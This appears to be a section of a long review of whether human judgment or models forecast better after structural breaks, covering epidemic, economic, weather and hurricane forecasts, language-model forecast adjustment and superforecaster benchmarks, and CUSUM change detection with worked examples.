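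This seems to match the pattern in Germany and Poland, but it depends on the measure. *Aggregating human judgment probabilistic predictions of COVID-19 transmission, burden, and preventative measures* (Codi, Luk and colleagues, 2022) scored the same rounds by the percentage error of the median forecast. For cases, the average error was 33.5% for the crowd and 32.8% for the models. For deaths, it was 7% for the crowd and 10% for the models. People did relatively better on deaths by this measure, so the idea that people are good at cases and models at deaths needs more evidence.

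Codi and colleagues also asked the crowd how common the new variants of the virus would become. The average error was 57%, far worse than for deaths. Unfortunately, there was no model to compare with the crowd on this question, even though a new variant can make an existing model obsolete.

These comparisons also started late. By October 2020 the pandemic was well under way, and the competing teams had built their models for it, so the results are little help in deciding whether people should override a model built before the break. McAndrew and colleagues describe two surveys that covered the early months. In one, which ran from February to May 2020, American experts forecast confirmed cases accurately a week ahead and gave an early warning of how serious the disease was. In the other, British experts did better than laypeople but still underestimated the impact. We can't tell from either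 survey how a model would have done on the same questions.

### Familiar and unfamiliar diseases

If people forecast unprecedented events better than models do, their advantage should be largest for a disease that is new to a region. Farrow, Brooks and colleagues (2017) provide a rough test in *A human judgment approach to epidemiological forecasting*. On their website, Epicast, people saw the course of an epidemic so far and drew the rest of the curve. Epicast then took the median of the drawings.

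Volunteers used Epicast to forecast the American influenza seasons of 2014–15 and 2015–16, with an average of 16 people taking part each week in the first season and 12 in the second. Their combined prediction was closer to the truth than each of four statistical systems more than half the time. It did best when forecasting one to four weeks ahead, but the statistical systems were better at assigning probabilities to the timing and height of the season's peak. Epicast was one of two winners in the first season's official contest and one of three in the second.

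In 2014, as the mosquito-borne disease chikungunya was invading the Americas, Farrow and colleagues asked 12 experts to forecast its spread in 55 countries and territories. More than half of the predictions for ten weeks ahead were off by over 50%. Epicast was not among the six winners of the chikungunya forecasting contest, though the organisers reportedly placed it in the top quarter. In the German and Polish study, Bosse and colleagues summarise the two results by saying that people could outperform models on influenza but tended to do slightly worse on chikungunya.

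This is the reverse of what the common view predicts. People had an advantage over models when the past was a good guide, but not when there were few earlier cases, probably because people learn from earlier cases too. The influenza page displayed the curves of previous seasons, so volunteers could see what a normal season looked like. Experts on chikungunya had nothing similar to start from, so unfamiliarity probably increased their errors as well as the model's.

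Farrow and colleagues list reasonable predictions for events without precedent among the advantages of human judgment. But they also conclude that Epicast works best for regular events with plenty of historical data, and that showing people typical seasons almost certainly does harm in a highly atypical season, especially a pandemic.

The influenza and chikungunya results are hard to compare because the public forecast influenza while a few experts forecast chikungunya, the rival systems were different, and the chikungunya figures were cumulative, so errors built up from week to week. Finishing in the top quarter is a respectable result, but it does not support the idea that human forecasters do especially well when there is little historical data to go on.

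### Economic forecasts: the centre and the spread

Economists have a similar problem with forecast ranges. A density forecast gives a probability for every possible value of growth or inflation, and judgment can move its centre, widen it, or skew it towards one side. *Does judgment improve macroeconomic density forecasts?* (Galvão, Garratt and Mitchell, 2021) separates these effects for British growth and inflation. It starts from a statistical model's density and uses entropic tilting to give it the professional forecasters' centre, spread or skew, while otherwise changing it as little as possible.

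Moving the centre tended to help at short horizons and when the economy was unusually uncertain. This is some of the best evidence for the common view, since uncertainty is high when a break may be under way. The forecasters' views about the spread made short-term forecasts worse, though they could improve estimates of extreme risks at longer horizons. Their views about the tilt mostly made forecasts worse.

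The exception came at the end of the recession that followed the 2008 crisis. The models were slower to reflect the lower risk of a slump, and tilting them toward the forecasters' judgment improved longer-term growth forecasts. Human judgment therefore helped during the return to normal conditions, which is also a structural break. Overall, Galvão and colleagues found the models' density forecasts hard to beat.

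*Are macroeconomic density forecasts informative?* (Clements, 2018) compared the density forecasts in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters with benchmark densities that assumed an average amount of uncertainty. At the shortest horizons, the forecasters' combined densities did not beat the benchmark for either growth or inflation, even though people should have an advantage there because they can see whether the present is calm or turbulent. This result and the overconfidence of the COVID-19 crowds suggest that, in uncertain times, the centre of a forecast should come from people and its width from past errors.

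*Judgment in macroeconomic output growth predictions* (Pedersen, 2024) seems at first much less favorable to the economists. It uses forecasts of American growth that economists gave to Bloomberg between 2000 and 2022. Official statisticians publish three successive estimates of growth for each quarter, and the paper reports that judgment improved accuracy for 19% of economists forecasting the first estimate, 12% for the second and 24% for the third.

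However, Pedersen couldn't see the economists' models, so he used the median of all their forecasts in place of a model and treated each economist's distance from it as judgment. The median already contains everyone's judgment, and averaging cancels many individual mistakes, so most people will be less accurate than the median even if their judgment is good. In the American COVID-19 surveys, the combined forecast was more accurate than 62% of the individual ones. The economists were also estimating growth in a quarter that had already ended. Pedersen's result is a good reason to pool forecasts, but it is weak evidence about whether people beat models after a break.

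Two older studies used unpublished model forecasts from the United States and Britain. According to Pedersen, both found that judgment generally improved accuracy, and the American study found that forecasters tended to adjust too much, as the simple theory of adjustment predicts.

### Recessions and the years after 2020

Professional forecasters have a poor record of predicting recessions. The Survey of Professional Forecasters asks its participants how likely the American economy is to shrink in each of the next few quarters. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) examined the average answers from 1968 to 2019 and found that those made four quarters ahead had "virtually no discrimination ability", meaning the probabilities were hardly any higher for quarters when the economy shrank than for quarters when it grew. *Predicting Economic Recessions Using Machine Learning Algorithms*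 (2017) also calls the record of economic forecasts on recessions very poor.

After a crisis, human judgment can help correct a model whose forecasts still assume pre-crisis conditions. Ganics and Odendahl (2023) studied a standard model of the euro area, which forecasts several economic series from their own recent values and each other's. After the financial crisis, it persistently overpredicted growth. Adding survey forecasts helped reduce the loss of accuracy caused by structural breaks. An intercept correction can also remove this kind of persistent bias, so the improvement does not necessarily mean that the survey respondents understood the crisis.

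*LGB+* (Goulet Coulombe, 2026) compared the American survey with seven machine-learning methods. Goulet Coulombe's own method, also called LGB+, builds a forecast from many small decision trees and simple linear relationships. The table shows typical errors divided by those of a basic model that uses only the last four quarters of the series it forecasts, so values below 1 are better than the basic model. The earlier period runs from 2007 to 2019. The later one starts in 2021 for inflation and 2022 for the other two series, and ends in early 2025.

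| | Survey, 2007–19 | LGB+, 2007–19 | Survey, later | LGB+, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, one quarter ahead | 1.07 | 0.67 | 1.15 | 1.39 |
| Unemployment, four quarters ahead | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.49 | 1.56 |
| Growth, one quarter ahead | 0.90 | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.07 |
| Growth, four quarters ahead | 0.93 | 1.04 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Inflation, one quarter ahead | 0.86 | 0.90 | 1.59 | 1.03 |
| Inflation, four quarters ahead | 0.80 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.18 |

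Goulet Coulombe argues that the survey held up well in both periods, except on inflation, because people have an edge when policy changes the rules. The unemployment figures support this. When the Federal Reserve raised interest rates in 2022, several of the models' indicators behaved as they had before past recessions. For example, production of materials such as paper and chemicals fell. The models therefore predicted a recession that never came, and only the survey forecasters avoided this mistake.

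In his own results for growth in the later period, at least six of the seven machine-learning methods beat the survey at every horizon. The survey's typical error in forecasting inflation one quarter ahead was 59% larger than the basic model's, in years when inflation rose further than it had for decades.

The forecasters' success with unemployment and their failure with inflation may have the same cause. People who expect conditions to stay close to normal will be right when an alarm is false and wrong when the change is real. If this is why the results differed, the survey forecasters were good at ignoring a false alarm, which is valuable but nearly the opposite of the skill the common view credits them with. Unemployment also moved little in those years, so repeating the latest figure might have done well too.

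The models were also at a disadvantage, because Goulet Coulombe re-estimated them only once every two years. He left out 2020 and, for growth and unemployment, 2021, because the extreme figures would have outweighed all the others. His comparison therefore covers the aftermath of the pandemic but not the shock itself.

### How modellers repaired their models in 2020

Most economic models work best near the average of past data, so they forecast the 2020 shock poorly. Goulet Coulombe, Marcellino and Stevanović (2021), in *Can Machine Learning Catch the COVID-19 Recession?*, describe several ways economists responded. Some added an intercept correction to their forecasts, which reduced the errors. Others gave more weight to past periods that resembled the present one.

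Schorfheide and Song left the pandemic months out when they estimated their model, because those few observations changed its forecasts so much. *Modeling Macroeconomic Variations After COVID-19* (2021) accepts that this works shortly after the shock but says it "cannot be a sustained solution". Each passing month adds to the data the model has to ignore. The paper proposes instead to add measures of the pandemic to the model's inputs, so that the model can attribute the collapse to the virus and keep its ordinary relationships for everything else.

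Goulet Coulombe and colleagues tried more flexible models on 112 monthly indicators of the British economy. Some popular methods, such as random forests, can't forecast values outside the range of their past data. A random forest groups past months with similar conditions and forecasts the average outcome of the group that the present month falls into. If weekly hours worked have never fallen by more than 3% in the data, the forest can't forecast a fall of 10%, whatever its inputs.

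A variant that fits a small linear model within each group doesn't have this limit. Some versions forecast the unprecedented fall in hours worked without predicting disasters in employment and house prices that never happened. For some indicators, the best machine-learning methods cut errors by 40–50% compared with a simple benchmark.

People had to choose each of these repairs. Deciding that April 2020 should not count, or which past crisis the present one resembles, is a judgment about whether the break will last. The pandemic hubs also mixed judgment with modelling. Bosse and colleagues tried to keep human intervention out of their renewal model in Germany and Poland, but on 9 November 2020, a week after the lockdown announcement, they changed how it handled the most recent weeks because the new version gave more stable estimates. In their British study, they note that most epidemic models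 contain some human judgment and that the human forecasters were free to consult models. Comparing human and model forecasts in a crisis therefore partly means comparing judgment applied to the forecast with judgment applied to the model.

### Few shocks and flexible scores

These studies include many thousands of forecasts but very few breaks. The British tournament covered 13 weeks of one epidemic, and misjudging a single peak made several weeks of forecasts in a row inaccurate. The American surveys had six rounds, nearly all while cases and deaths were falling. The evidence comes from one pandemic, two influenza seasons, one chikungunya invasion, and a few turns in the economy. Another forecast of the same wave adds much less information than a forecast of a different wave would.

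The choice of score can also determine which forecasts perform best, as it did in Britain. The ordinary and logarithmic scales are both valid, but they suit different decisions. A hospital manager who needs a bed for every patient should prefer the ordinary scale, because it measures the absolute number of extra cases. The logarithmic scale is better for an official who wants early warning that an outbreak is doubling. A study is more convincing if the researchers chose the score to suit a particular decision before they saw the results.

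Selective reporting is harder to rule out. Human forecasts of an outbreak exist only if someone organised a crowd at the time, and the organisers usually hope the crowd will do well. Results from a crowd that dwindled to two people or did badly may never appear in a journal. Modellers, by contrast, can run new models on an old crisis as often as they like, and they know how it ended when they choose what to try. The British experiments with flexible models, for example, took place after the collapse they were meant to forecast. People who know how a crisis ended can't forecast it fairly, and neither can a language model whose training data describes it.

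## AI models tested on events outside their training data

Many of the models in the earlier comparisons were much weaker than current AI. A better model may fail less often when conditions fall outside its training data, and a model that reads text may detect a strike from news reports, as a human planner does. When the main model fails, a second model may also be a better fallback than a person.

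### Record-breaking weather

Weather is a good test of AI on conditions outside its training data, because the data cover the whole globe and some places break records every year. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

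The AI models were trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather. Zhang and colleagues found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind between 1979 and 2017 for each calendar month in each square of a fine grid over land. They counted any value beyond those limits in 2018 or 2020 as a record. The year 2020 alone had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. One heatwave can break records in many neighbouring squares, so there were far fewer separate events than records.

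Over all of 2020, the three AI models beat HRES at nearly all lead times, except Pangu-Weather on temperature. On record-breaking events alone, HRES beat all three at almost every lead time, by the widest margin for forecasts a few days ahead. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record. Their forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold ones, as if there were a soft limit near the old extreme. HRES had nearly the same error for cold records whatever the margin, and it underpredicted heat and wind records only mildly.

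Zhang and colleagues blame how the AI models learn. A neural network fits patterns to past weather data, which contain no examples beyond the old extremes. Unlike a random forest, it can predict values outside that range, but nothing in training corrects it if its predictions level off there. HRES instead solves equations for how air moves and exchanges heat, which are the same at 45°C as at 35°C.

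There is another possible reason, which has nothing to do with extrapolation. Training that minimises squared error teaches a model to forecast the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose that the best available evidence puts tomorrow's temperature at 38°C on average, with a standard deviation of 2°C, and that the local record is 40°C. Forecasting 38°C is then correct. If we look only at the days that end up above some threshold $r$, however, the forecast $m$ will be too low by an average of

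$$E(Y-m \mid Y>r) = \sigma\,\frac{\phi(z)}{1-\Phi(z)}, \qquad z=\frac{r-m}{\sigma}$$

where $Y$ is the actual temperature, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, and $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative probability of the normal distribution. For days above 40°C the shortfall is about 3.1°C, and for days above 42°C it is about 4.7°C. A perfect forecast of the average therefore shows the same growing error that Zhang and colleagues found. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, make this argument and conclude that growing errors alone don't prove that AI models can't extrapolate.

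HRES has an advantage in such a test because it simulates one possible future instead of averaging over many. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, checked this on heat records in 2022. In more than 80% of cases, HRES's forecast was warmer than the average of the European Centre's physics-based ensemble, a set of 50 simulations with slightly different starting conditions. So averaging makes forecasts less extreme even when every simulation obeys the laws of physics.

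Because choosing cases by their outcome can mislead, Zhang and colleagues also compared HRES with GraphCast only where both had forecast a record, and HRES still did better. A forecaster could check that condition before the outcome is known. When Van Velthoven and colleagues reran the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid, the results were less clear. For heat, the better model depended on which dataset they treated as the truth. For wind, HRES still had smaller errors on the records that occurred, but the AI models did better when measured against ERA5 in cases where both kinds of model had forecast a record.

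### Newer weather models

Zhang and colleagues expected AI ensembles, which forecast a range of outcomes, to have similar trouble with records. Both replies tested this in October 2026 using forecasts for 2022 and found that AI ensembles generally forecast record temperatures better than the physics-based ensemble did.

Van Velthoven and colleagues scored only the part of each forecast that lay beyond the old record $r$:

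$$\int_r^\infty \left[F(z)-\mathbf 1\{x\le z\}\right]^2 dz$$

Here $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most $z$, $x$ is the actual temperature, and the second term is 1 if $x \le z$ and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. The score penalizes giving too little probability to a record that was broken, or a lot of probability to one that wasn't. Two days ahead, the four AI ensembles scored 18–34% better than the physics-based one for heat and 34–41% better for cold. Ten days ahead, they scored 2–10% better for heat and 9–17% better for cold. Three of the four also did better on wind records, while the fourth, a deliberately small model, did 29% worse two days ahead.

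Much of the improvement for heat came from fewer false alarms. For Google's WeatherNext 2, about 99% of the gain two days ahead came from cases where no record was set. For the heat records that did occur, Van Velthoven and colleagues found that its full forecasts were 3% worse than the physics-based ensemble's. Fewer false alarms would still help a warning service. The cold results are better evidence that AI can forecast the extremes themselves. On the most extreme cold records, WeatherNext 2's average score was about half the physics-based ensemble's (0.38 against 0.74, where lower is better).

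Wessel and colleagues tested WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, another Google model, on heat records. They also tested a corrected version of the physics-based ensemble. The correction used forecasts from 2018 and 2019 to estimate how to shift the ensemble's average and change its spread in each place.

| | Improvement in Brier score for records, three days ahead | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
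|---|---|---|
| Physics-based ensemble | – | 39–45% |
| Physics-based ensemble, corrected | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

The simple correction removed most of the complete misses without anyone having to recognise a heatwave, but it forecast records about 40% too often.

These rankings depend on what counts as a record. ERA5 contains 622,799 record cases for 2022 and the European Centre's operational data contain 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. Against ERA5, the AI models' advantage was inconsistent. Wessel and colleagues also checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations. The AI models again did better, by 7–10% for forecasts three days ahead. Each reply covers a single year, and Van Velthoven and colleagues' most extreme group of heat records has only 28 cases, some of which may belong to the same heatwave.

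Whichever model is best, the alternative to a failing weather model in these studies was another model. It helps if the two models fail for different reasons. Zhang and colleagues found that the AI models tended to make errors on the same events, possibly because they had learned from the same data. If two models each have a typical error of 4°C and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, the average of their forecasts has a typical error of

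$$4\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

This is 3.9°C with a correlation of 0.9, so the second model hardly helps, but it falls to 3.1°C with a correlation of 0.2. It can therefore be worth running a physics-based model alongside an AI model, as Zhang and colleagues recommend, even when the AI model is more accurate on average.

Predicting record-breaking weather is an easier test than predicting through a structural break. The laws of physics don't change during a heatwave, and Van Velthoven and colleagues note that a local record may resemble weather from elsewhere in the model's training data. A distributor, by contrast, has no equations that still hold after losing its largest customer. Its closest substitute for an independent second model is a crude one that adapts quickly, such as using last week's sales as the forecast.

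### The 2026 hurricane season

Hurricane forecasting allows a more direct comparison between AI models and people. Specialists at the US National Hurricane Center study many models before issuing an official forecast of each storm's track and strength. The center began using AI models in June 2025, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), an AFP report. Its specialists could therefore see the AI forecasts before issuing their own.

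The official forecasters would have predicted storm tracks better by copying Google DeepMind's model. Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist at a Miami television station, reports in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) that, up to 6 September, the model beat the official track forecasts by as much as 30% five days ahead. It was ahead at most lead times for the second year in a row. The model and the official forecasts were about equal on storm strength. Lowry's *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026) reports that the model was still ahead on tracks in mid-October. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that, averaged over longer periods, its three-day cyclone forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day ones.

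For Hurricane Isaias, which hit Florida in October, the physics-based ensembles predicted landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late, with track errors more than double the five-year average. Three days ahead, DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours and came closest to the correct location. Here the AI model would have been the better fallback, whereas Zhang and colleagues found the opposite for record-breaking events.

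Isaias was the only Atlantic hurricane of 2026. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) describes a very strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, which brought a record number of storms to the Pacific and a quiet season to the Atlantic. The season was unusual, but El Niño recurs and appears in past data. The results are strong evidence about ordinary expert adjustment, but much weaker evidence about structural breaks.

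Some of the specialists' loss in accuracy was deliberate. Lowry explains that they prefer gradual changes because people planning an evacuation can't easily use a forecast that swings back and forth every six hours. Suppose a model's track jumps 100 miles east. If half of such a jump lasts on average, the best response is to move the official track 50 miles. If 90 miles of it lasts, a 50-mile move leaves the official forecast 40 miles off. The 2026 figures suggest that the specialists were often too cautious, but not always. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii, DeepMind's model had the lowest overall track error but jumped around, and James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

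The center's operations chief, Dan Brown, told AFP that the specialist is "more important than ever". He said an algorithm doesn't analyze live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure, and that specialists choose which models to trust and how to blend them. Software already does some of this blending. One program, HCCA, combines the best models and corrects their biases as the season goes on, and by early September it had the best record for forecasting storm strength.

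People may improve forecasts more by repairing models than by adjusting forecasts one at a time. The European Centre's AI model badly underestimated the strength of storms in 2025. In August 2026, its developers added a simple statistical correction that would have cut the previous year's errors to a third. They had to notice the problem first, but the same correction could then apply to every later storm.

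### Language models that adjust forecasts

Unlike a weather model, a language model can read that workers at a bottling plant are about to strike. If the union has announced the strike, the model may have the same broken-leg cue as the planner. It still has to estimate how far sales will fall, which planners often misjudge.

*JudgeCast* (Kwon, Jeong and Lee, 2026) describes a system that copies the way planners adjust forecasts. First, a forecasting model, Chronos-2, projects sales from past figures. A language model, GPT-5 mini, then labels the effect of other inputs, such as promotions or the weather, as strongly down, down, none, up or strongly up, and chooses how much to add to or subtract from the forecast. These inputs were numbers, so the study didn't test whether the language model could find events such as a strike in the news.

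JudgeCast also builds a memory. Once the actual sales are in, the language model gets the first forecast's error and proposes four other sets of labels that might have worked better. The system calculates the adjustment each set leads to, compares them with the original, and stores the best one if it would have improved the forecast. When a similar situation comes up later, the language model receives the stored example.

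Kwon and colleagues tested the system on electricity prices, electricity demand and daily sales at ten Rossmann drugstores, where the inputs included promotions. It beat the other methods in their main comparison on all seven datasets. The drugstore results show how much the system's performance depended on the memory.

| Drugstore sales | Squared error, compared with no adjustment |
|---|---|
| Adjusts without labels or memory | −2% |
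| Labels each input first, no memory | 0% |
| Remembers its own past adjustments that helped | +59% |
| Remembers the best adjustment found afterwards | −29% |

Without memory, the language model barely improved the sales forecast. When its memory held only its own successes, its adjustments were much worse than making none. The model improved the forecast by systematically working out what it should have done. Companies that record the reasons for adjustments could ask planners to review their own decisions in the same way.

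Kwon and colleagues describe three kinds of failure in forecasts of American electricity prices:

- **Wrong direction.** The system raised a forecast that was already too high, or lowered one that was too low. This was more likely when the inputs were only slightly unusual and similar past cases pointed both ways.
- **Needless adjustment.** The first forecast was already nearly right, and the adjustment moved it away from the actual price. Similar past cases had supported the change.
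- **Missed reversal.** The forecast needed raising at first and lowering later in the same period, or the other way round, but the system kept adjusting in one direction.

Company planners also make the first two mistakes. Missed reversals would matter most when a disruption ends, for example if a system keeps cutting its sales forecast after a strike is over and shops have begun to restock. Kwon and colleagues illustrate these failures but don't count them, so we can't tell which is most common.

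Giving the extra information directly to the forecasting model sometimes worked better than adjusting its forecasts. On German electricity prices, direct inputs cut Chronos-2's squared error by 67%, while JudgeCast cut it by 29%. When Kwon and colleagues shifted one of the inputs by 12 hours, direct inputs cut the error by 13% and JudgeCast cut it by 17%. On British COVID-19 data, direct inputs made the forecasts 12% worse, while JudgeCast made them 7% better. A company should therefore probably put reliable information, such as a promotion calendar, directly into the forecasting model and use a language model for information whose timing or meaning is less certain.

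### Language models and expert forecasters

Tests that describe events in text mostly ask for probabilities, such as the chance that a government will fall by June. Models have improved quickly on these tests. According to *Foresight Arena* (2026), GPT-4 did not do significantly better in a 2023 test than a constant answer of 50%. A year later, a group of twelve language models was about as accurate as a crowd of 925 people.

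The best-known benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that the best language models trailed superforecasters by 0.017 on the Brier score and projected that the models would catch up in November 2026. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters by July.

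Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024. The latest AI systems answered entirely different questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. This is a serious weakness for studying structural breaks, because the humans and the AI systems were not forecasting the same events. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

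Other comparisons from the same summer put people slightly ahead. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists four quarterly contests, from mid-2024 to mid-2025, in which professionals scored better than AI systems, and the difference was statistically significant in three. Professionals still led individual systems on a current leaderboard. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated in July 2026 that the very best people still had a small lead, which would disappear in about six months. These results give little reason to expect a typical manager to forecast public events better than a good AI system.

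Some of the apparent skill of both human and AI forecasters may come from copying. For questions taken from prediction markets, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price, which is already a good forecast. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) examined all 527 forecasters that the benchmark had tested by 11 August. Among those with enough results, 442 did worse than the price they were given, and none reliably did better. The superforecasters and one AI system came closest. Improving a good forecast without private information is apparently hard for everyone, which fits the evidence from company planners.

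### Which human advantages may last

People are losing their advantage in noticing public events. A language model with access to the news can read about a strike, a lockdown or a new tariff as soon as a planner can, and for thousands of products at once. A planner who only passes on the news will soon add very little. The specialists' advantage in reading live storm data may also shrink, because developers have started building weather models that work directly from observations.

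The advantage of private knowledge should last longer. A customer may tell a salesperson that it is about to change suppliers, and no model can use that fact until someone records it. Managers also know before anyone else when a warehouse will close or a product will be dropped, because they make those decisions. That advantage doesn't require any skill at forecasting.

Private knowledge is still a poor reason to give a planner the final say over the forecast. The planner could report that the customer is leaving and how certain this is, and a model could estimate the effect from similar past losses. For a first-ever event, there may be no similar losses, and the planner's guess may be the only estimate available. In most other cases, the company needs the planner's information more than the planner's forecast.

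In the soft-drinks example, a current AI system could read about the strike in the news and find the 600 cases in the company's stock records. But if the plant's manager had phoned the planner to say the union would probably settle on Sunday night, the system would not have known.

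## How an AI system can recognise that conditions have changed

Before an AI system can hand a decision to a person because of a structural break, something has to detect the break. The system's designers can monitor the model's errors, its input data, or news and staff reports. Asking people to watch the figures instead is a poor option, since laboratory subjects reacted too slowly to clear changes and saw changes where there was only noise.

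### Adding up forecast errors

The simplest alarm goes off when a single forecast error is unusually large, such as three standard deviations. It catches big shifts quickly but doesn't use earlier errors, and several moderate errors in the same direction can be stronger evidence of a break than one large error. The cumulative-sum (CUSUM) rule, which E. S. Page published in 1954, combines errors over time.

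Let $z_t$ be the forecast minus actual sales, divided by the standard deviation that the errors had in normal times. The rule keeps a running total

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + z_t - k)$$

and raises an alarm when $C_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$. In normal times the errors average zero, so subtracting the allowance $k$ pulls the total down. The floor at zero stops a long run of good weeks from building up a credit that a break would first have to use up. A second total, with the sign of $z_t$ reversed, catches sales above the forecast.

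Suppose the distributor's model forecasts 1,000 cases every week, its errors normally have a standard deviation of 50 cases, and $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$. After week 3, a rival quietly cuts its prices, which lowers average weekly sales by 100 cases, or two standard deviations.

| Week | Sales | Standardised error | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,030 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 970 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 1,010 | −0.2 | 0 |
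| 4 | 910 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 880 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 920 | 1.6 | 4.3 |
| 7 | 890 | 2.2 | 6.0 (alarm) |

After the price cut, the total rises by about 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 a week, so it passes 5 in the fourth week. The total also gives an estimate of when the break happened. Bourazas (2026), in the lecture slides *Statistical Process Control*, places the change just after the last zero, which here is week 4. An online textbook chapter, *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, estimates the size of the change as the allowance plus the final total divided by the number of weeks since the last zero, which here is 0.5 + 6.0/4 = 2 standard deviations, or 100 cases. Subtracting 100 from the next forecast is an intercept correction, so for a simple shift in level, the system can calculate the correction from the same total that raised the alarm, even if nobody has heard about the rival.

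The same chapter lists the average time each kind of alarm takes. The CUSUM figures are for the two-sided version with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$.

| Shift, in standard deviations | Periods until one error exceeds three standard deviations | Periods until a CUSUM alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

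CUSUM is much faster for small shifts and slightly slower for very large ones, so people often run both.

At a rate of one false alarm per product every 465 weeks, or about nine years, a company that monitors 1,000 products will get about two false alarms a week. If each product has a real break once in ten years, the company also has about two real breaks a week, and roughly half of its alarms are false.

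### The price of fewer false alarms

The company can raise $h$ to get fewer false alarms, but it will then detect real breaks later. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give the limit on how good this trade-off can be. If $A$ is the average time between false alarms, then for large $A$ the shortest achievable delay is about

$$\frac{\ln A}{D}$$

where $D$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different the data are before and after the change. When the mean of a normal series moves by $\delta$ standard deviations, $D = \delta^2/2$. A shift half as large therefore takes about four times as long to detect. Avoiding false alarms is cheaper, because the delay grows only with the logarithm of $A$.

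An approximation in Bourazas's slides implies that, for the company with 1,000 products, raising $h$ from 5 to about 9.7 would cut false alarms from about 112 a year to one. The average delay in detecting a shift of two standard deviations would rise from four weeks to seven, and the delay for a shift of one standard deviation would rise from ten weeks to about twenty. Fewer false alarms are probably worth the longer delay for cheap products but not for the few products that earn most of the money, so the company might use different thresholds for the two groups.

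Statisticians have proved that CUSUM, tuned to the right size of shift, has the shortest worst-case detection delay of any rule with the same rate of false alarms. The proof assumes independent observations and known distributions before and after the change. Under those conditions, a company needs more data or different data to detect changes faster without raising more false alarms.

### When the errors mislead

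Forecast errors are often correlated, for example because a warm spell raises sales for several weeks, and this makes CUSUM raise more false alarms. Bourazas shows that a one-sided CUSUM designed to raise a false alarm every 200 periods raises one every 38 when the correlation between one error and the next is 0.5. The usual remedy is to fit a second model that predicts each error from the previous one, then apply CUSUM to the part it doesn't predict. This is especially important for forecasts several weeks ahead, because the same unexpected events cause errors in consecutive forecasts.

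An alarm doesn't prove that the level has moved, either. If sales merely become twice as variable, the same CUSUM goes off after about 15 periods on average.

A model that adapts quickly can hide a break. Suppose the distributor uses exponential smoothing with a fraction of 0.3. After a shift of two standard deviations, and ignoring noise, its errors are 2, 1.4, 0.98 and 0.69. With 0.5 subtracted from each error, the running total peaks at about 3.1, well below the alarm threshold of 5. The forecast has mostly recovered by then, but the distributor still doesn't know that a rival cut its prices.

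Some breaks even reduce an outdated model's errors. In one simulation in *Online detection of distributional changes for time series in metric spaces* (2026), the correlation between one period and the next rises from 0.30 to 0.85 while the mean and variance stay the same. If the distributor's sales changed this way, a week 100 cases below average would be followed, on average, by a week 85 below instead of about 30 below. The typical error of a model still using 0.30 would fall from 0.95 to 0.76 standard deviations of sales, because sales would be easier to predict. An updated model's typical error would be 0.53. An alarm triggered only by rising errors would therefore miss the change.

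### Error monitoring in companies

A test that looks for any change in the errors, including an improvement, could catch such a break. *MLOps Monitoring at Scale for Digital Platforms* (Hu, Rombouts and Wilms, 2025) presents one built for a delivery company that forecasts demand in 32 areas of London for each 15-minute period. At the end of each day, the test compares the average error of the day's 60 forecasts for an area with the average since the last detected change. If they differ significantly, an engineer gets an alert and decides whether to retrain the model.

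On data from January 2019 to March 2021, which include the first COVID-19 lockdowns, this method forecast more accurately than every alternative except retraining all the models daily, which Hu and colleagues consider too resource-intensive. It was also four times faster than a manual version. The number of alerts could still be a problem, because 32 tests a day at the conventional 5% level would give an engineer one or two false alerts a day on average.

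An alarm is worth having only if it works better than a fixed schedule. *When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?* (Katz, 2026) tested this on 47,982 monthly series from a forecasting competition, looking at when to search for a new type of model instead of re-estimating the old one. One alarm used a tracking signal, a method related to CUSUM that rises when recent errors fall mostly on one side. It triggered nine searches per series, but a fixed schedule with nine searches was just as accurate, so the timing of the alarms did not improve accuracy.

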